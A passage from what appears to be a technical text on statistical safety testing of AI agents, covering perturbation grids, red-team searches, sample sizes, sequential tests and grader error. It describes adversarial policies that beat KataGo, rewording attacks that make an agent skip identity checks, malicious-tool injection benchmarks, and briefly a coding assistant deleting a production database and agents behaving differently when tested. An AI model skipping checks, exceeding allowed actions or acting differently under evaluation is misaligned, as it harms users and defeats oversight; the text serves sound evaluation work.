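| Each cell separately | 122 | 3,050 |

Even an agent with a violation rate of only 0.1% in every cell would pass the second of these tests just 23% of the time, because it must complete all 1,475 episodes without a violation. Allowing one violation per cell raises the requirement to 93 episodes per cell, but the same agent would then pass about 90% of the time.

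The number of cells grows quickly with each new factor. Four factors at five levels each make 625 cells, and separate claims about all of them need 184 clean episodes per cell, or 115,000 in total. Most of that increase comes from having more cells to test, because the correction for multiple comparisons grows slowly as cells are added.

### Mapping where an agent may operate

GS and colleagues use such a grid to map an agent's operational design domain, the set of conditions under which it may operate. They add noise of 0%, 5% or 10% to the agent's sensor readings and to its movements, which makes nine cells, and run 10,000 episodes in each. Unfinished tasks and excessive cost both count as failures. A cell belongs to the domain if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. The nine bounds hold jointly with 90% confidence.

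These are the failure rates with Gaussian noise for their best agent on the task with the simulated robot:

| Sensor noise | No actuator noise | 5% actuator noise | 10% actuator noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% (pass) | 3.1% (pass) | 3.0% (pass) |
| 5% | 38.9% (fail) | 39.7% (fail) | 39.6% (fail) |
| 10% | 67.4% (fail) | 67.3% (fail) | 68.2% (fail) |

The agent tolerates errors in its movements but not in its sensors. A buyer can see from this map which component needs attention, which the average failure rate over the grid (about 37%) would not show. Locating the point between 0% and 5% sensor noise at which the agent becomes unsafe would require more cells in that range.

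An agent that passes under a severe change may still fail under a milder one, so results for severe changes cannot fill the gaps for milder ones. In a simulated car task, an agent trained with PPO exceeded its cost budget in 20% of episodes on the ordinary layout, 91% on layouts with changes labelled mild, and 68% on layouts with changes labelled hard. The labels reflected the designers' idea of difficulty.

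Cells near the limit also need careful interpretation. Without noise, the car agent failed in 4.60% of episodes, narrowly exceeding the limit. It passed with 5% and 10% actuator noise, failing in 4.44% and 4.35% of episodes. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the map is not good evidence that the car drives more safely with noisy actuators.

A map of violations alone can be misleading. In a task where a simulated ant has to run below a speed limit, the PPO agent exceeded its cost budget in 98% of ordinary episodes. With 5% sensor noise, it never exceeded the budget, but its task failure rate rose from 16% to 86%, so it had probably stopped running fast enough to break the limit.

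### Faults and rewordings in language-model agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied random perturbations to agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench, the predecessor of the account agent's benchmark, simulates customer service at an airline. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

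Each agent attempted every task five times. The perturbation tests added five rewordings per task, written in the style of a hurried user with typos and abbreviations, as well as changes to data formats and field names, and random faults in the agent's tools. For each kind of perturbation, the robustness score is

robustness = min(success rate with the perturbation / success rate without it, 1)

Most models scored close to 1 when tested with faults and changed formats, but their scores for rewording varied widely. On τ-bench, most of the strongest models lost little from rewording, while on GAIA several lost a lot. *Key Findings*, the Princeton group's own summary, calls it counterintuitive that models handle real technical faults but do worse when a request is phrased differently.

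Part of the explanation may be that the faults were a much weaker perturbation. The test program selected each tool call for a fault with probability 0.2, but then retried the call up to three times before the agent saw an error. The retries succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls in which a fault reached the agent was

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

In a task with ten tool calls, the agent has only a 19% chance of seeing any fault, so even an agent that gave up at the first fault would keep about 81% of its successes. A rewording, by contrast, affects every attempt. The high scores suggest that the models recover from occasional faults, but a fair comparison with rewording would need a test in which the agent sees faults much more often.

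The robustness scores also measure task success, so they can miss a loss of safety. If a reworded request led the account agent to skip its identity check but still complete the order, its score would not change. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording tests could have shown whether the coding assistant that deleted a production database would reliably obey the instruction not to do so. To find out, an evaluator would have to count violations separately for each kind of perturbation.

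They measure safety itself with two scores. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as verifying the customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. GPT-4o reads the record of each task and decides. For severity, each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst violation: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The harm score is one minus the average of these weights, so a higher score means milder violations. Together, the two give

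safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and the average weight is 0.5, its compliance is 0.9, its harm score is 0.5 and its safety is 0.95.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the agent's ability to predict its own success. They argue that safety violations are rare and extreme, so an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would score almost as high overall as one that always behaves well. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint. Because the safety score weights violations by severity, it counts one high-severity violation the same as four low-severity ones.

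Recent models broke the rules less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. But the test is too small to support a strong claim about any of the models. If all 130 episodes (26 tasks, each repeated five times) were independent and free of violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.3%. But repetitions of the same task are not independent, and they are even more alike because the models always chose their most probable next word where the settings allowed it. Counting only the 26 tasks, which allows for any amount of correlation between repetitions, raises the bound to 10.9%. Even this bound assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the requests the agent will face.

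### Why random tests cannot cover an attacker

Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their study. If q(δ) is the probability of change δ and p(δ) is the violation rate under it, the average and worst-case rates are

average = Σ q(δ) p(δ), worst case = max p(δ)

Testing with perturbations drawn at random from q bounds the average violation rate. It gives almost no information about the maximum rate over perturbations, because a perturbation can be arbitrarily rare under q and still cause a violation every time.

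Suppose one rewording in 10,000 makes the account agent skip its identity check. A test of 299 random rewordings has a 97% chance of including none of the harmful ones, and the evaluator would then correctly conclude that at most 1% of rewordings are harmful. A fraudster whose software tries 30,000 rewordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The fraudster can then use it in every conversation, which raises the violation rate in those conversations from 0.01% to 100%. An attacker who learns from near misses may need far fewer attempts.

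Evaluators can establish a worst-case claim by testing every change in the family, if the family is small and finite. For some neural networks, they can also use convex relaxation, which calculates limits on the network's output for all input changes up to a given size. However, these limits apply to a single decision, and an attacker can disturb every decision in an episode. For most agents, the only practical option is to search for a harmful change and report how extensive the search was.

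### Attacks on game-playing agents

Game-playing agents provide some of the clearest evidence of the gap between average and worst-case performance. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an agent solely to defeat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The agent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by provoking serious blunders, although amateur players easily beat the agent, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

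The best-known version is the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. Even novices can learn to defend against it, so a defence looked feasible. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. This further training used only 8% as much computation as the defence. Testing against the original attacker alone, however many games were played, would not have revealed this weakness.

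For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the program to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved program. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on, but a new attacker won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. In those games the program examined 512 possible continuations per move, which puts it well above the superhuman level. The attack became less effective when the program searched further ahead.

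For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but it also lost to cyclic attacks. They suspect that self-play, the standard training method, is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little reason to explore the strange positions these attacks create.

Later research on other games has found similar limits. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested attacks on agents in many-player settings, including the strategy game StarCraft II. Retraining the victims gave poor protection. A stronger defence called PATROL worked with one attacker and one victim if the defender knew about the attack beforehand, but it failed when the number of attackers changed and the attackers retrained. Defences can therefore stop a known attack and make new ones harder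 to carry out, but in these experiments they did not reliably stop attackers that had adapted to them.

### Reporting a failed search

A successful search gives a lower bound on the worst-case violation rate. The evaluator takes the most harmful change found, runs new episodes with it, and calculates an interval for the rate from those episodes, because the rate seen during the search would be biased upward, as with the worst of several agents. A failed search gives no upper bound. Its value as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if one existed, so a report should give the method, the budget, and the results on agents with known faults.

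The description of the method should state what the searcher could see and change. Tseng and colleagues let their attackers query the victim's network on any position but not read its weights. Some searches train an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, some use tree search to find the best response to a particular agent, and others collect many different situations in which the agent does badly. If one method fails, that is weak evidence that the others would fail too.

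Random changes provide a check on a search for the worst case. If the search does less harm than random changes from the same family, it has not found the worst case. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker that removes some of a poker player's available actions, and compares it with random removal in the same number of game situations. The noise that GS and colleagues call adversarial seems to fail this check. With noise of up to 6% on its sensors, their best agent on the robot task failed in 2.9% of episodes, the same rate as without noise. Uniform noise of 5% raised the rate to 25%. If both kinds of noise use the same scale, the worst case at 6% must be at least 25%.

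The attack budget should cover the number of attempts, the computation and the number of separate searches. In one of the poker experiments, the victim's average reward fell from −0.06 before the attack to −0.5 after five rounds and −1.9 after 25. An evaluator who stopped at five rounds would have seen about a quarter of the drop measured after 25.

Separate searches matter because an attacker's training is subject to chance. If each search has a 30% chance of finding an existing fault, five independent searches will all miss it 17% of the time, and ten will miss it 3% of the time. Three of the Go programs in the arms race seemed unusually robust because the attackers trained against them won relatively few games. The final attacker beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

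A controller can also look robust because nobody tuned the attack's settings to it. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained attackers to disturb what simulated robots observe. They trained 2,328 per controller, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one robot controller were often ineffective against another.

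Testers can check whether a search works by running it on agents with known faults. In Go, the undefended KataGo is such an agent. If an attack can't beat it, the attack's failure against a defended version is no evidence that the defence works. For the account agent, the developer could train ten copies to skip the identity check, each under a different unusual condition, and give them to searchers who don't know the conditions. If the searchers find all ten faults, the 95% lower bound on their success rate is 74%, and if they find nine, it is 61%.

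These figures indicate how much a failed search should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator considers it equally likely that the real agent does or does not have such a fault, and the search finds 74% of them. After a failed search, the probability of a fault is

(0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5) = 21%

The calculation applies only to faults that are about as hard to find as the planted ones. A developer who plants obvious faults will get a high success rate and learn little about subtle ones.

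A report on the account agent might therefore read: "Ten separately trained attackers, each with 20,000 conversations and no access to the model's weights, found no wording that made the agent skip its identity check. The same procedure found nine of ten planted faults." A reader can judge from this whether a determined fraudster would have more time, better access or a different method. If a later search succeeds, the amount of computation it used is also worth reporting. Tseng and colleagues treat the computation needed to train a winning attacker as one measure of robustness, so a developer can show that a defence has made attacks require more computation even though it has not stopped them.

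## Comparing agents, stopping early and retesting after changes

Many safety decisions compare two agents instead of checking one agent against a limit. The account agent's developer wants to know whether a new language model breaks the rules more often than the old one, and a laboratory wants to know whether a penalty during training makes navigation agents safer. These comparisons need more data than putting an upper bound on one rate, because chance affects both measured rates. Developers also tend to try several versions, look at results before the test is over, and change the agent again afterwards, all of which violate the assumptions of the ordinary formulas.

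### How many measurements a comparison takes

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose an evaluator takes n measurements of each agent, each with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference if the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Solving for n gives

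n = 2 · ( z(α/2) + z(β) )² · σ² / δ²

where α is the false-alarm rate, β is the chance of missing a true difference, and the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. With these values, n is about 15.7 times σ²/δ², and halving the difference quadruples the number of measurements.

If each measurement records whether an episode contains a violation, 2σ² becomes p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' violation rates. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from 1% then takes about 2,300 episodes per agent, and distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500. If the comparison is between training methods, each measurement is a training run, and n is the number of runs per method.

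*How Many Random Seeds?* introduced deep reinforcement learning researchers to this calculation in 2018. Like Henderson and colleagues, it shows that two groups of training runs can appear to differ even when both use the same algorithm. With five runs in each group, a t-test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). In a second example, two variants of an algorithm differed by 1,382 points on average, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A one-sided test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs each, and a 19% chance with ten.

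The formula needs a value for σ, and small pilot studies tend to underestimate it. In one of the paper's calculations, a researcher who needs 17 runs per algorithm would plan only seven if the pilot estimated the standard deviation as 0.6 instead of 1. The paper therefore recommends a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is more than most published studies use in total. It also recommends the t-test over the bootstrap. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

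Language-model agents vary in the same way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave 12 combinations of model, surrounding program and sampling setting the same 500 software tasks, ten times each. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes about nine repetitions of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks.

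On a single task, the noise can be much larger relative to the differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Comparisons based on three attempts per pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and resolving the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 attempts each.

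### Significance tests and intervals

*How Many Random Seeds?* advises choosing a significance test and a number of runs beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues recommended interval estimates instead. The case for intervals is that a test reduces the evidence to "significant" or "not significant". Results with p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 get opposite labels although the evidence is almost the same, and many readers take "not significant" to mean that there is no difference. An interval shows how large the difference could be.

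The case for planned tests is that reporting an interval doesn't make a small study informative. An interval from five runs may be too wide to support any decision or, if it comes from a bootstrap, narrower than it should be. A developer who sees the interval before deciding what result would be acceptable can also usually interpret it favourably.

The two camps disagree less about safety testing than they seem to. An interval is the better way to report a result, but a release decision is yes or no, so someone has to specify in advance which intervals would allow a release. Power analysis then gives the number of episodes needed to make the interval narrow enough.

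### Showing that an update is no less safe

Suppose the old account agent breaks a rule in 2 of 200 conversations and the new one in 6 of 200. The observed rate has tripled, but the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 1 percentage point lower to about 5 points higher, so the test does not show that the update preserved safety. A developer who treats a non-significant difference as evidence of preserved safety benefits from testing less, because smaller tests are less likely to find a significant difference.

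A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse than the old one by at least a fixed margin until the data rule this out. The margin is the largest increase in the violation rate that the evaluator would tolerate. The new version passes if the upper end of the interval for the increase is below the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that checking the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, and that the evaluator must fix the margin before seeing the data.

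Medical researchers use this method to test whether a gentler treatment works well enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, with a margin of 8 percentage points. The lower dose did 0.1 points worse, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The whole interval was within the margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

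The sample size is calculated as before, except that the difference used is the gap between the margin and the true increase. If both versions of the account agent break a rule in 1% of conversations and the margin is half a percentage point, the developer needs about 6,200 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of passing. If the new version is actually a quarter of a point worse, which is still within the margin, the developer needs about 28,000 with each.

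Agent benchmarks are often much too small to show that a change has left performance nearly the same. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which studies agents that must follow a policy, tested whether its method kept an agent's task reward within 0.10 of the original. It compared six sets of runs on the same 15 tasks. Four of the six failed the test only because their intervals were wider than the margin. In two sets with the same configuration, the reward changed by 0.133 in opposite directions. The paper treats the question as unresolved and estimates that answering it would take ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

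Non-inferiority also does not establish whether the old version was safe. If the margin is slightly above half a point, five successive updates can each pass while being half a point worse than the version before, which leaves the fifth 2.5 points worse than the original. A developer can prevent this drift by comparing every update with the same early version, or by also requiring each update to meet an absolute limit.

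### Testing both agents on the same scenarios

Part of the noise in a comparison comes from the choice of scenarios, and an evaluator can remove much of it by giving both agents the same ones. Suppose an old and a new agent face the same 1,000 customer requests. Both commit a violation on 20 of them, only the old agent does on 3, and only the new agent does on 12. An analysis that ignores the pairing compares 23 violations with 32 and finds no significant difference (p is about 0.22).

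The exact McNemar test uses only the 15 requests on which the agents differ. If the agents were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to fail each of these requests, as in 15 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 12 would then have a probability of 3.5%. The 20 requests that both agents fail don't show which is safer, and leaving them out removes their noise.

Pairing does not guarantee precision. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares language models by resampling the same scenarios for both. Two of them, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Qwen3.6-27B, had the same observed rate of misaligned behaviour, but the interval for the difference ran from −16.2 to +16.2 points. The paper rightly does not claim that either is safer, but the interval is also too wide to show that they are equally safe.

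The McNemar test treats the scenarios as independent, but a shared random seed can break that assumption. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied a benchmark in which 400 attacks try to make an agent use a malicious tool. The benchmark stores the tools in a Python data structure whose order depends on a setting called the hash seed, so a single seed determines where the malicious tool appears in the agent's list in all 400 cases. For one small Llama model, changing only the seed altered up to 17% of the individual outcomes, although the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because many changes cancelled out.

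Averaged over seven agents, the variance of the attack success rate between seeds was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce, so the standard deviation was about 1.3 times as large. If this were the only noise in a comparison, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 13%. When Bounite and Iklassov gave each case its own random tool order, the variance ratio fell to 0.9.

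They also used the same tool orders for both sides of a comparison. One defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. In single-seed runs, it appeared to lower the small Llama model's attack success rate by 4.5 or 1.8 points, depending on the seed. They then planned a new test in advance, with eight new sets of tool orders, and ran the agent with and without the defence on each set. The success rate was lower with the defence all eight times, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence made no difference, the chance of all eight differences going in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or 0.8%. After correcting for testing two agents, p was 0.016.

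### Choosing the best of several

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, which are versions of the agent from different points in training, and tests each for 50 episodes. All 20 have a true violation rate of 2%. Each has a 36% chance of showing no violations, so about seven probably will, and the chance that at least one will is over 99.9%. The developer picks one of these and reports a violation rate of zero, but its true rate is still 2%, the same as the others.

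The usual upper bound also fails for the chosen checkpoint. After 50 clean episodes, the 95% bound is 5.8%. If all 20 checkpoints had a true rate of 5.8%, each would have a 5% chance of a clean test, and at least one would pass with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes and base the claim only on those. The developer can instead keep the original episodes and divide the permitted error by 20, as with a grid of perturbations, but this raises the bound from 5.8% to 11.3%.

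An evaluator who compares two equally safe agents on 20 independent kinds of violation, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, which would be a false alarm. The evaluator can correct for the number of comparisons or, if one kind of violation matters most, name it as the main comparison before the test.

Choosing agents by performance can favour unsafe ones. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on how to use the data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A randomly chosen run had a 3% chance of being a rule-breaker, but the best of 20 runs drawn from the 312 would be one at least 37% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first rejected the rule-breaking runs. They then picked the best of three compliant attempts using one set of flights and scored it on another. The chosen program was reliably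 better than one from a single attempt.

### Stopping early

Testers want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear, especially if each episode takes a person's time or risks damaging a robot. But every look at the data gives the agent another chance to pass. The four plans for a 1% limit range from 299 episodes with no violations to 773 with at most three. An agent with a true violation rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one of them. If the developer starts with the first plan and moves to the next after each failure, the same agent has about an 11% chance of passing at some point.

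Abraham Wald's sequential test, which *Asymptotic e-processes* (2026) traces back to 1945, lets the evaluator look after every episode. It compares an unacceptable violation rate, say 1%, with one the developer hopes to show, say 0.2%. The evaluator keeps a running ratio of how probable the results would be under the two rates, starting at 1:

- A clean episode multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
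- A violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
- The agent passes when the ratio reaches 20 and fails when it falls to 0.1.

A spotless agent passes after 373 episodes, and each violation adds about 200 to that number.

The threshold of 20 works because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true violation rate is 1%, the gains from clean episodes and the losses from violations balance on average. If the rate is higher, the ratio falls on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general form of this result, Ville's inequality, which covers every stopping time. An agent with a violation rate of 1% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, however often the evaluator checks the ratio.

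For an agent with a violation rate of 0.2%, the sequential test needs about 550 episodes on average and passes the agent about 94% of the time. The fixed-size plan with a similar chance of passing this agent has 773 episodes. For an agent with a rate of 1%, the sequential test takes about 320 episodes on average, compared with about 390 for the fixed plan, which can stop at the fourth violation. The sequential test needs more episodes only if the agent is nearly perfect, because the shortest fixed plan requires just 299 episodes without a violation.

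Wald's test checks a single limit on the violation rate. An anytime-valid bound extends the same betting argument to every possible rate and excludes each rate whose gambler has reached 20 times the starting stake. The 95% guarantee covers the upper bound after all episodes together, so the developer can stop whenever the bound is low enough. This bound is slightly higher than an ordinary one. If the gambler puts half the stake on a violation rate of zero and the other half on bets that keep some money after a violation, the 95% bound after 1,000 clean episodes is about 0.37% instead of 0.30%.

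Some versions also let the evaluator choose the next test based on earlier results, which is useful for following up on near misses. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proves that its false-alarm rate holds under both adaptive sampling and optional stopping.

For robots, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test for comparing two policies that needs close to the smallest possible number of trials on average. The test stops quickly when one policy is clearly better and continues when the two perform similarly. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests reached a decision, on average, well before the 1,000 trials of a fixed plan, and they saved even more trials when evaluators gave partial credit for unfinished tasks.

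### Reusing old episodes after a change

All of these methods assume that the agent stays the same during the test. Once the developer changes it, the earlier episodes are evidence only about the previous version. The agent can also change without the developer's involvement, because, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note, the company hosting a model can alter the software behind a fixed model name at any time. Retesting the account agent against a 0.1% limit at 99% confidence takes 4,603 clean conversations after every update.

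Old episodes are still useful if the change affects only some of them. Suppose a developer adds a confirmation step to refunds, and 3% of conversations involve a refund. If everything else stays the same, the overall violation rate can rise by at most 3 percentage points. If the developer then tests 299 random refund conversations with the new step and finds no violations, the violation rate among refund conversations is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so they contribute at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

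*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. An agent issues computer commands, and a second model scores each command's risk. A gate uses the score to run the command, end the episode, or refuse the command and let the agent try again. Before installing a stricter gate, the evaluator recomputes what the new gate would have decided in each recorded episode, stopping at the first decision that differs from the old gate's.

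If the old and new gates make the same decisions throughout an episode, the recorded outcome stands. If the new gate would end the episode early, the record shows the harm up to that point, and the developer declares the loss from stopping. If the new gate would refuse a command but let the agent continue, the record doesn't show what the agent would do next. The evaluator then has to restore the computer's saved state and run the rest of the episode, or assume the best and worst possible outcomes in turn.

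Zhao and colleagues tested two gates of the third kind using 7,200 recorded episodes. Harm meant the agent had executed a command that the test's policy forbade.

| Estimated share of episodes with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the records alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| With reruns of the blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| In live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Their rule, fixed in advance, approved a gate if 95% bounds put harm at no more than 25% and task success at no less than 37%. The records alone were not enough to decide either case. With the reruns, the rule rejected the first gate and approved the second, the same decisions it reached in the live tests. The reruns took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably, not counting the calls used to produce the original records.

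The method assumes that nothing else changes, that a restored episode behaves like a live one, and that the agent doesn't react to the change in advance. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on tasks more often than the old records predicted. The records also have to show when harm occurred. For one gate that ends episodes, the evaluators could certify that harm was at most 6.4% with this information, but only that it was at most 15.9% without it, because they could not tell whether harm had come before or after the stop.

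The method fails almost completely when the developer replaces the language model. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 recorded episodes, and it reproduced none of the episodes, so the old records provided no evidence about its safety. Rewording the prompt may well have the same effect, because the model reads the prompt before its first action. After changes like these, the developer has to test again from the beginning.

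### A limit over the agent's lifetime

Some agents change so often that the sequence of approvals needs its own guarantee. Suppose a developer retrains the navigation agent every week and approves each version at the 95% level. If every candidate were just over the limit and the tests were independent, the chance of approving at least one unsafe version within 20 weeks would again be 64%, and it would keep rising with each further update.

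Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, limit this probability over an unlimited number of updates by giving later tests smaller shares of a fixed error budget α. In the simplest version, test number k gets

αₖ = α / ( k(k + 1) )

The first test may use half the error budget α, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so that the shares add up to α. The Dejavu method wastes less of the budget because the share used to test an approved version carries over to the next test.

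Dejavu also avoids running an untested agent in the real environment. A safe older agent keeps working there while the developer trains a candidate in a simulator. The evaluator then applies importance sampling to the older agent's episodes. For each action so far, the evaluator divides the candidate's probability of choosing it by the older agent's. The product of these ratios is the weight applied to each cost. The weighted costs give an anytime-valid upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, and the candidate replaces the older agent only if this bound is within the limit. An inaccurate simulator makes good candidates rarer but does not weaken the guarantee.

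The weights limit how much an agent can change in one update. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the older agent to choose each of 100 actions, the final weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and a few episodes dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise large differences between the candidate and the older agent, and assume a known cap on the weights. If the true weights exceed the cap, the estimate is too low and the candidate looks safer than it is. They also assume that the first agent is safe and that the developer never uses the test episodes to train or choose the candidate.

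Dejavu was tested on three simulated tasks, with 20 training seeds each and simulators deliberately set to underestimate the danger. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe agent was allowed to be at most 10%, including 2.5% for the first agent. Dejavu stayed within this limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that remained safe. An older method that also tests each candidate before release was safe but barely improved the agent. CPO, which learned directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe agents.

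The experiments alone cannot establish the 10% figure. Even a perfect record over 20 seeds would leave an upper bound of 13.9%, so the guarantee depends on the proof and its assumptions. "Safe" here also means the expected cost is below a limit, so an approved agent may still cause rare, serious accidents. The proof assumes independent episodes in an environment that never changes, but an agent may need weekly retraining because its surroundings keep changing.

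## Errors that more episodes do not reduce

More episodes reduce random error but not bias. In a safety test, bias can come from a grader that misreads conversations, tasks that contain mistakes, a test population that differs from real use, or an agent that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

### Graders that make mistakes

A grader can miss a violation or flag a clean episode. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean episodes that it flags. The test then records

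observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the account agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of conversations, and a language model with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate grades 100,000 of them. It flags 90 of the 100 real violations and 999 of the 99,900 clean conversations. The observed rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are wrong.

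Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. In the example, it corrects the rate from 1.09% back to 0.1%.

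The evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of episodes that people have also labelled. This adds uncertainty. If p is the observed rate over n episodes, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean episodes and violations in the calibration set. Grading more episodes reduces only the first term. Lee and colleagues show that with unlimited graded episodes, the width of the interval depends entirely on the human labels.

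For rare violations, the correction can require too many labels to be practical. With 1,000 clean conversations in the calibration set, the interval for the account agent's violation rate extends about 0.7 percentage points either way, seven times the rate itself. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 48,000 labelled clean conversations. People could get the same precision by grading a random sample of about 3,800 conversations themselves. The correction needs so many labels because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, one of which is uncertain. It can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one grader's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

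Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use similar reasoning to test an agent against a limit. They calculate the rate that the grader would record for an agent exactly at the limit, then lower the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the evaluator has 100,000 graded conversations and human labels for 1,000 clean conversations and 200 violations. To pass at 95% confidence, the agent must then have no more than about 0.57% of its conversations flagged. Even an agent that never breaks a rule would fail, because the grader would flag about 1% of its conversations. The method suits higher limits better, such as the 25% in one of Feng and colleagues' simulations. They also derive how accurate a grader must be before it improves on human labels alone.

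For rare violations, having people check every flag takes less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 conversations and confirm 90 violations. The evaluator then only has to correct for missed violations, by dividing the confirmed count by the grader's sensitivity. If the developer plants 200 violations and the grader catches 180, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. However, planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified to estimate how often it misses cases, but still reports the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

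### Error rates that depend on the agent

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a safety grader against human labels on 270 responses and reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, both as shares of all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The paper treats its measured rates of unsafe behaviour as lower bounds because the grader's false negatives outnumbered its false positives. But when both error rates are about 13%, the measured rate is too low only if more than about half of the responses are unsafe, and it would be too high for a safer model.

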